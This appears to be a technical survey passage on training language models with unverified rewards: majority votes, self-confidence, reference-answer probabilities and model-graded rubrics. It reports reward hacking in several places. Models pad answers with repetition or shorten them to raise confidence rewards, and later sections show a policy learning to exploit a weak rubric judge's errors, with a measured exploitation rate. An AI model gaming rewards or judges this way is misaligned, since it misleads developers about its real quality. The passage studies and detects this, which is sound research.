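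A model can also increase its confidence reward by changing how it writes the response. Some methods reward the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on this reward learned to give overly brief answers.

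Averaging entropy over tokens removes the penalty for length but rewards repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with near certainty, so each repetition lowers the average. Models trained on entropy rewards padded their responses with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded more slowly. A vote depends only on the final answer, so the model can't raise the reward by making its wording more predictable.

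### What sharpening changes and what it leaves alone

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards work by sharpening, and they prove it in most detail for the majority vote. Suppose p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If the label stayed fixed and training continued until it had the best balance between the reward and the KL penalty, whose weight is β, the new probability would be

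$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β at 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%. Repeating the process from each new policy raises it to 83% and then 93%. The formula gives the same increases whether or not the answer is right.

The theorem states that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its probability. The researchers checked both assumptions in experiments. They also give a rate of convergence, but actual training may converge more slowly because it takes one step per vote instead of going all the way to the optimum.

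According to the theorem, responses that reach the majority answer keep their relative probabilities. If sound traces were twice as common as unsound ones among those responses, they remain twice as common. The vote can make an answer near-certain without improving the reasoning behind it, a weakness it shares with filtering traces by their final answer.

To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. Training turned two wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

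The theorem applies to one question at a time, but training on one question can change the majority answer on another. The theorem therefore does not rule out TTRL's large gain on AMC, where single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority vote. That could not have happened if every question had kept its initial majority answer. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where its most confident response was mostly wrong. It still went from wrong answers to right ones on two unseen problems.

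Sharpening can also raise average accuracy while leaving the model unable to solve problems it used to solve some of the time. Suppose that on half of a set of problems, the right answer is the model's most common one and appears in 60% of attempts. On the other half, a wrong answer appears in 60% of attempts and the right one in 30%. Average accuracy is 45%. If training sharpens the model until it always gives its most common answer, average accuracy rises to 50%, because the model now always solves the first half and never solves the second. The share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts falls from 97% to 50%.

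A developer who saw only the five-point gain in average accuracy would miss that loss. Smaller losses are also easy to miss in the published averages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, gained 23.8 points on average over four benchmarks but lost 1.4 points on GPQA. Evaluators need to compare the model's results before and after training problem by problem, counting gains and losses separately, to detect such losses.

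### Why longer training ends in collapse

Training on votes often works well for a while. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with true answers and once with majority votes. At first, training on votes worked as well as training on true answers, or better. Later, the vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and performance on three benchmarks fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

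Wrong labels appear to be the main cause of the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with true answers, with all the majority votes, and with only the correct votes. Performance rose and then fell sharply only in the run that used all the votes, where label accuracy had been falling steadily before the collapse. Once the model's mistakes had changed some votes from right to wrong, training reinforced those mistakes, which could then make more votes wrong.

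Some models collapse sooner than others. In He and colleagues' experiments, reward accuracy fell to almost nothing within 40 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and within 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Another 1.5B model, which had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 80% throughout. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' claim that collapse is inevitable, although that model might have collapsed in a longer run.

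He and colleagues suggest using collapse to test candidate models, by briefly training each one on its own votes. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training on true answers. They say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires true answers. A developer without a key would need another sign of collapse, and the vote reward would not work because it keeps rising.

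### Why a small set of problems can escape

The same training is much less likely to collapse on a small set of problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition alone did not cause the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the stable 32-problem run and only about once in the 16,384-problem run that collapsed.

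This helps explain why TTRL worked on competitions with only a few dozen questions. MATH-500 is close to the size at which models collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes through it, whereas the run on 512 problems made about 37.

Training can be stable even when every label is wrong. In one test, He et al. chose 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the votes was right and the model was settling on its wrong answers. Its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose, so, as with random rewards, a higher benchmark score does not show that the reward was accurate.

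The researchers hypothesise that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. Consistent with this, after 600 steps the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. This is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a larger set would pull the model towards wrong answers.

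Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism based on the parameters that problems share. He considers N questions with two possible answers, + and −. For question i, let z_i be the logarithm of the odds that the model answers +. He splits it into two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter u_i affects only question i. The parameter v affects every question, as a general preference for answering + would, and λ is the strength of its influence. On average, training then moves z_i at the rate

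$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, F is the average push that a vote gives a question towards its current majority, and ⟨F⟩ is the mean of F over all questions. The first term is sharpening. It slows down as N grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term is the shared drift, which receives a contribution from every batch and doesn't slow down.

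If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel. Random sampling soon tips the balance slightly, say towards +. As long as most questions are undecided, the tilt strengthens the pushes towards + and weakens those towards −, so it grows. For votes among three samples, undecided means that the probability of answering + is between 21% and 79%. Sharpening eventually moves the questions out of this range. With few questions, it does so in time, and each question settles on its own majority. With many, the tilt grows first, and all the questions end up with the same answer. The critical number of questions is roughly

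$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where δ is the size of the initial tilt and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Weaker sharing therefore allows more questions, and a model that is unsure of its answers collapses with fewer of them. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions. Its closeness to the 512 problems in the language-model experiment is a coincidence, because Ding chose the value of λ.

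Ding tested the idea on a small neural network that had to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version often collapsed, more so with more training questions. A second version, built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference, could not have a general preference for one answer, and it never collapsed. When Ding added such a preference back in, the network collapsed again, in virtually every run once the preference was strong enough.

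This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse, at least in a small network with two answers. The theory is less useful for predicting when collapse will happen. Predictions from the untrained network were right about which outcome was more likely in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding also tried rewarding the network for keeping its answers balanced between + and −. It stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

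### Better votes and outside checks

Some remedies try to extract more information from the responses the model has already written. *Beyond Majority Voting* weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, so two confident responses can outvote three less confident ones. It also gives different labels to different subgroups of responses. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy to 41.4%, from 37.0% with plain votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) sets a strict standard for accepting a majority answer as correct, and adds negative labels that steer the model away from some answers. Such methods can reject a weak majority, but both would accept a mistake that the model makes often and confidently.

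Outside evidence can catch some of those mistakes. Liao and colleagues had a second language model translate each response into a short Python program, then ran the program. If its output matched the response's answer, the response counted as five votes instead of one. Suppose six responses give a wrong answer and three give the right one. If two of the three pass the check and none of the six does, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 6.

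With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested. The check was right only 73.2% of the time, mainly because the translation into code was unreliable. Giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding all the others, which would have removed right answers that the check failed to confirm. With a very weak translator, the labels were less stable than with plain voting.

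The difference was larger on logic puzzles in which each of two characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Each puzzle has four possible solutions, so wrong answers can be split among only three options. The untrained model solved 52.1% of the puzzles. Training on plain votes lowered this to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%. For these checks, the second model wrote each puzzle as logical constraints, and a program called a solver tested them. A proof checker such as Lean could similarly test the majority answer in mathematics that can be stated formally. He and colleagues point out that such programs don't become less reliable as the model's answers become more sophisticated.

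If no program can check the answers, a developer can pay people to label some of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this with true labels for 20% of the training problems. CARE is their method for choosing which problems to label, and the figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
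| Votes, plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because wrong majority votes on the rest still harmed the model. The results improved when the researchers trained on the labelled fifth alone.

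CARE sorts the problems in each batch into three groups. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority vote is to be right, using the model's internal activations, response lengths and the distribution of answers. CARE keeps the problems whose votes look reliable and trains on them with the vote as the label. For the others, a second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the training update, and the developer pays for labels where the expected change is largest. CARE drops the remaining problems.

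To measure that change, the researchers compare the advantages A that the true label would give the responses with the advantages Ã from the vote:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

If the vote is right, s is 0. In the earlier example with ten wrong responses, two of which say 7, s is about 3.2. For the yes-or-no question with a wrong six-to-four majority, s is about 6.3, the maximum for ten responses. A true label is more useful in the yes-or-no case because some responses are right and using the vote as the label penalises them.

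The study says it aims for the best performance a model reaches at any point in a run, which favors methods that later collapse. Finding that point also requires a set of problems with known answers, even for a method that trains without any. Both classifiers learn from labels people supply, so CARE works only where someone can identify the right answer. On a contested moral question, there may be no correct label for people to supply, and the majority answer is only the opinion the model expresses most often.

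## The probability of a reference answer as the reward

Many questions come with a written answer that no program can reliably compare with a model's response. Developers can still use this reference answer for training. The model writes its reasoning, a program replaces the model's own answer with the reference, and the reward is the probability the model gives to the reference after that reasoning. Reasoning that leads towards the reference makes it more probable and so receives a higher reward. Confidence rewards also use the model's own probabilities, but this method uses the probability of a reference the model did not write, so it does not reward the model for being sure of a wrong answer.

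### From exact match to probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree. They start from ordinary RLVR and assume that only one string counts as correct. Let c be the trace, a the model's answer and a* the reference. An exact-match checker pays 1 if a is identical to a* and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x,c)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\big]$$

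The sum in the middle runs over every answer the model could write after the trace. Only the term for a* is nonzero, and it equals the probability of a*. Sampling an answer and checking it therefore gives the same reward, on average, as using that probability directly.

The probability is a less noisy reward than an exact-match check. If a trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, an exact-match checker gives a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient estimate is never higher with VeriFree's reward. Computing the reward takes one extra pass through the model and doesn't require a second model in memory.

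The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)\;+\;\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\,\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\Big]$$

The first part is reinforcement learning on the trace, rewarded by the probability of the reference answer. The second is fine-tuning on the reference answer, weighted by the same probability. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other traces for the same question from each trace's reward in the first part. Suppose four traces give the reference answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. After the subtraction, their rewards, called advantages, are +0.47, −0.07, −0.20 and −0.20. The second part trains the model to write the reference answer after all four traces, but six times as strongly after the first as after either of the last two.

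The equivalence holds only for exact match, so a correct answer written in a different form from the reference still receives little reward. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as replacing the false positives of model verifiers with the false negatives of exact match.

### Longer references: RLPR and JEPO

For a long reference, the probability of the whole answer is close to zero whatever the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose reference had fewer than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, lifted that limit by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

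$$r=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t}\pi(a^*_t\mid x,c,a^*_{<t})$$

In their example, two traces give the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product is five times as large for the second trace, while the mean only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. Using the mean therefore keeps one unexpected synonym from ruining the reward. Replacing the mean with a length-normalized product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, which is below the untrained model's 41.4%.

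The mean also reduces the effect of important words on the reward. Suppose the reference is "The treaty was never ratified", and a trace concludes that it was ratified. The model might give "never" a probability of 0.02 and every other word 0.9, for a mean of 0.72. A correct trace that gave all five words 0.9 would score only 0.18 more. If the reference had a hundred words and only the probability of "never" changed, the difference would be less than 0.01.

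JEPO, the method Tang and colleagues developed for long answers such as proofs, uses logarithms instead. Its goal is to raise the log-probability of the reference, averaged over all the traces the model might write. Sampled traces don't give an unbiased estimate of that gradient, so Tang and colleagues maximize a lower bound, which follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log\pi(a^*\mid x,c)\big]$$

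The reward for each trace is now the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that trace. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the reward stays informative when a long reference is very improbable.

The logarithm also rewards hedging. Suppose one policy always writes noncommittal traces that give the reference answer a probability of 0.5. Another writes traces that commit to an answer, and half of them give the reference a probability of 0.98 while the other half give it 0.02. Both policies get an average reward of 0.5 under VeriFree, but JEPO's bound is −0.69 for the first and −1.97 for the second. Tang and colleagues tighten the bound by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. For a sample of one 0.98 trace and one 0.02 trace, the tightened bound is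 also −0.69.

JEPO fine-tunes the model on the reference answer with a weight of 1 after every trace, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches poor reasoning. If a trace concludes that there are seven apples but the reference is 6, JEPO still trains the model to write "6" after it. VeriFree hardly trains the model to do this, because the reference is improbable after such a trace.

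### Results on general questions

For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues used about 61,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web. They compared VeriFree with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that another group had trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests that cover many academic subjects.

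| Qwen3 base model | Benchmark | Untrained | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

On average, VeriFree therefore did about as well as the verifier, or slightly better, but the results differed by subject. On SuperGPQA, VeriFree trailed the verifier at all three model sizes in philosophy (by 2.0 to 4.3 points) and history (by 0.3 to 1.5 points). Answers in these subjects can vary more in wording than a number or a formula can, so the pattern fits a bias against rewording. The evidence is weak, though, because the results on MMLU-Pro were mixed and the history gaps are small.

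Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 non-mathematical WebInstruct questions. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1%, compared with 54.7% for a rule-based checker and 54.8% for a model trained with the same kind of verifier as in the table. The advantage over the rule-based checker was larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rose from 40.5% to 48.5%, compared with 44.4% with the checker. These gains are harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Qwen than the gains from random rewards.

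The methods rank differently depending on who ran the comparison. In Yu and colleagues' reproduction, VeriFree scored an average of 2.6 points below the verifier-trained model over seven benchmarks. A later group found that VeriFree scored much higher than RLPR on tests of logic, coding and writing. Gupta and Joshi point out that different graders can also give the same method different scores.

To check the reward, Yu and colleagues had people label eight responses to each of 50 general questions as right or wrong. They calculated the ROC-AUC, the chance that a right response gets a higher reward than a wrong one to the same question. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule-based checker scored 0.61, mainly because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and the model verifier scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put the figure for mean token probability at about 0.90. The reward also had almost no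 correlation with response length. But ROC-AUC only compares right responses with wrong ones, so it doesn't measure whether some right responses get higher rewards than others.

The evidence is weaker for long answers. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers and beat ordinary fine-tuning on proofs. However, they measured performance on proofs by the likelihood of the reference proof, which is close to what JEPO maximizes. A model could raise that likelihood by learning the reference's notation and order of steps, without producing valid proofs more often.

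### Two good answers to a history question

Suppose the question is why Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, and the reference is "The crown was bankrupt." A model writes four traces. The first concludes with the reference's exact words. The second makes the same point in different words, that the treasury had run out of money. The third stresses that the nobles had blocked new taxes, which is also a good answer. The fourth wrongly concludes that the king wanted support for a war with Austria. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities of the reference's words after each trace.

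| Conclusion of the trace | The | crown | was | bankrupt | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crown was bankrupt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.454 | 0.83 |
| The treasury had run out of money | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.53 |
| The nobles had blocked new taxes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.39 |
| The king wanted support for a war | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |

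VeriFree uses the product. With its baseline, the advantages are +0.44, −0.12, −0.16 and −0.17, so the update discourages the answer about the nobles almost as strongly as the wrong one. It also discourages the second trace, which differs from the first only in wording.

The second trace does better under RLPR's mean, ending up slightly above the group's average. The third is still well below the average, much closer to the wrong answer than to the first. With JEPO's logarithms, the two wordings of the same point differ by 2.5, slightly more than the 2.3 between the answer about the nobles and the wrong one.

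The reward applies to the whole trace, so training changes the reasoning as well as the final sentence. Traces about royal debt lead to "bankrupt" more often than traces about the nobility do. Over many questions by the same author, a model would learn which kinds of cause that author tends to name and would reason towards them from the start. This error is systematic, because a right answer earns more reward the more closely it resembles the reference.

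### Testing the remedies

To correct for some references being easier to predict than others, Yu and colleagues measure r′, the mean probability that the model gives the reference without any reasoning. They subtract r′ from the reward and set negative results to zero. Removing this step lowered accuracy on TheoremQA by 2.7 points. But r′ is the same for every trace of a question, so subtracting it can't change which trace ranks higher. If r′ is 0.45 in the history example, the four rewards become 0.38, 0.08, 0 and 0, so the good answer about the nobles and the wrong answer about a war both earn 0.

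A more direct remedy is to collect several references. If a set S of answers is correct, the derivation above gives the sum of their probabilities as the reward:

$$r=\sum_{a\in S}\pi(a\mid x,c)$$

Adding "The treasury had run out of money" to the set would raise the second trace's reward. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar in mathematics. They sampled answers from a trained 8-billion-parameter model, used a program to find those equivalent to the reference, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the extended set. Scores improved only slightly. But the experiment is weak evidence about history, because mathematical answers mostly vary in notation, and no program could have found the equivalent answers to a history question.

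Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that methods like RLPR overfit to the reference, and add a small bonus for variety. Let r(a*) be the mean token probability of the reference after a trace, and r(a) that of the model's own answer. The reward becomes

$$\alpha\,r(a^*)+\beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta\le r(a^*)/\gamma\big],\qquad \Delta=\max\big(r(a^*)-r(a),\,0\big)$$

with α at 0.99, β at 0.01 and γ at 10. A trace earns the bonus when the model's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. The idea is that a model on the verge of writing the reference has probably written something equivalent.

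The bonus would not help the second trace in the history example. After that trace, the model's own answer about the treasury is more probable than the reference, so Δ is zero. The bonus is also at most a thousandth of r(a*), so it can affect the ranking only when traces score almost the same.

To measure the effect on wording, Huang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the references. People checked 2,000 of the rewordings and found them all valid. DARL gave the rewordings a higher probability than RLPR did, but it also gave the original references a higher probability, so this does not show that the preference for the original wording shrank.

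Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.5 with RLPR and 70.9 with DARL on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing graded by another language model. DARL also scored 67.5 with the bonus switched off, so the bonus may account for the gain in writing, though it can't account for most of the gains in logic and coding. On an English logic benchmark, RLPR scored 31.9, DARL without the bonus scored 42.4, and DARL with it scored 43.9. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7 on WritingBench.

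### When the reference is one view among several

People can check that rewordings mean the same thing, but the answers about bankruptcy and the nobles give different causes. A developer who adds both to the set of references is deciding which interpretations count. Even then, the summed reward does not encourage the model to present both. A policy that always names bankruptcy can receive as much reward as one that divides its answers evenly between the two, and the fine-tuning part of the gradient gives the most weight to whichever reference is already more probable.

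The form of the reward matters too. Suppose 60% of the reference answers to a contested question express view A and 40% express view B, and let p be the probability that the model gives A. VeriFree's expected reward is

$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p$$

which is highest when p is 1. The model does best by always giving the majority view. With a logarithmic reward like JEPO's, the expected reward is 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.6. Like the Brier score for forecasts, it favours probabilities that match the frequencies. JEPO would therefore preserve the minority view, in the proportion in which the reference authors happened to hold it. Most datasets have only one reference per question, and then both rewards favour that author's view alone.

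*RLP* (2025) applies the same kind of reward to ordinary text rather than collections of questions, and proves the same inequality as JEPO. According to He and colleagues, the model reasons before predicting the next token, and the reasoning is rewarded for how much it improves the prediction. Whoever wrote the text becomes the reference author, and reasoning that anticipates a common opinion is rewarded more often than reasoning that anticipates a rare one. Turning a reference into separate criteria for a judge would make the reward depend less on exact wording, but criteria drawn from one author's answer can still reflect that author's choice of what matters.

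## Rubrics graded by a model in medicine and science

With a rubric, answers that make the same point in different words, such as "The treasury had run out of money" and "The crown was bankrupt", can get the same score. Training can still go wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric omits something important.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. Each model was given the question and a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria each.

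One question describes a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric lists the formula and the figure of 150 as essential, and an explanation of the lower dose as important. If the reference dose were wrong, a model trained with this rubric would learn the wrong dose, just as it would from a wrong answer key.

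Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and a response misses only the important one, the reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to ordinary RLVR.

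A pitfall criterion should be worded so that a response meets it by avoiding a mistake. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric instead describes the mistake, which is failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. A judge that applied it literally would reward a response for leaving out those risks.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and their labels, then gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights but hides how the judge weighed the criteria. This method gave the best results overall. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 responses per question, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

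### Where the improvement comes from

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested on a separate 1,000, so the training and test data came from the same benchmark. The rubric methods in this comparison used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
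|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the response directly | 23.9% |
| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points over direct rating, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpassed rating against a reference, but the difference was only 0.3 points. That gap is probably noise, since another table gives 32.4% for rubrics that o3-mini wrote without references.

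Writing the rubric from a reference answer added another 3.9 points, which suggests that the answer contained information the rubric's writer lacked. Rubrics written by people did no better, even though the test also used physicians' criteria. Access to a good answer seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

The medical knowledge of the model that writes the rubrics explains only part of the gain. When rubrics were written without reference answers, those from GPT-4o led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the policy, led to 31.9%. Asking a judge about particular points seems to help even when a weak model chose the points. Some of the gain could come from the rubrics' similarity to HealthBench, which also grades responses point by point. This similarity can't explain all of it, because science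 rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to direct rating.

The importance labels and pitfalls contributed little. In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% with the full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls, and 38.8% without importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls can't easily anticipate the mistakes that the model being trained will make. If so, a rubric can contain negative criteria and still do little to discourage bad answers.

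GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the main evaluation, so if the policy had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes, its test score would have risen as well.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used one judge for training and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) for evaluation. The panel saw the same responses and criteria as the training judge, so any difference between their scores came from how they applied the rubric.

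The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using each of two judges in both medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with open weights. On responses the model wrote before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it erred mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. In science, it wrongly marked 19.8% of all criteria as met and 4.4% as unmet.

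If about a quarter of the medical criteria were truly met, as the panel's scores suggest, the weak judge's J was roughly 0.6. Random errors at that rate would mainly slow training down. To find out whether the policy was instead learning to use the errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its responses to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous check:

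$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k(t)\, u_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k(t)}$$

Here w_k is a criterion's weight, n_k is 1 if the judge has newly accepted it, and u_k is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums run over every criterion of every test question. If the judge newly accepts criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, this exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. Requiring the panel to be unanimous makes the measure conservative.

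| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak medical judge, policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise because the policy finds more of the judge's mistakes or because it runs out of real improvements. Both may have happened here. Under the weak medical judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% by step 450. About a fifth of the gain was lost, although the paper puts the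 loss at a quarter. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

Because the panel is itself made of language models, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on passes and on failures and equals 100 when agreement is perfect. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The weak judge looks only slightly worse on this test, but the test used a fixed set of responses. During training, the policy could move towards responses that the judge graded wrongly.

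The study classified 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria. Consider a criterion from one medical rubric, which requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). A judge can wrongly accept a response in three main ways:

- It accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The response compares the two increases but never mentions hemodilution.
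- It treats something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%). The response says that blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason.
- It accepts something too general or slightly different (29.4%). The response says only that pregnancy changes the blood.

The grading instructions already told judges to reject a criterion if any part was missing, with an exception for lists of examples. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria might reduce how often judges accept a criterion that is only partly met, but it would not help a judge that reads unstated claims into a response.

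### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses to each question, and measured how probable those responses would be if the policy had not seen the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

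Here C is the rubric and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose ℓ averages −0.9 across the responses without the rubric and −0.5 with it, so Δ is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and leaves the other unchanged, Δ rises to −0.2. What the policy writes without the rubric is now closer to what it would write with it.

In all four main runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and then levelled off or fell. For the original policy and the two larger ones, stopping at the peak of Δ would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its best. The training judge's own reward did not show when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

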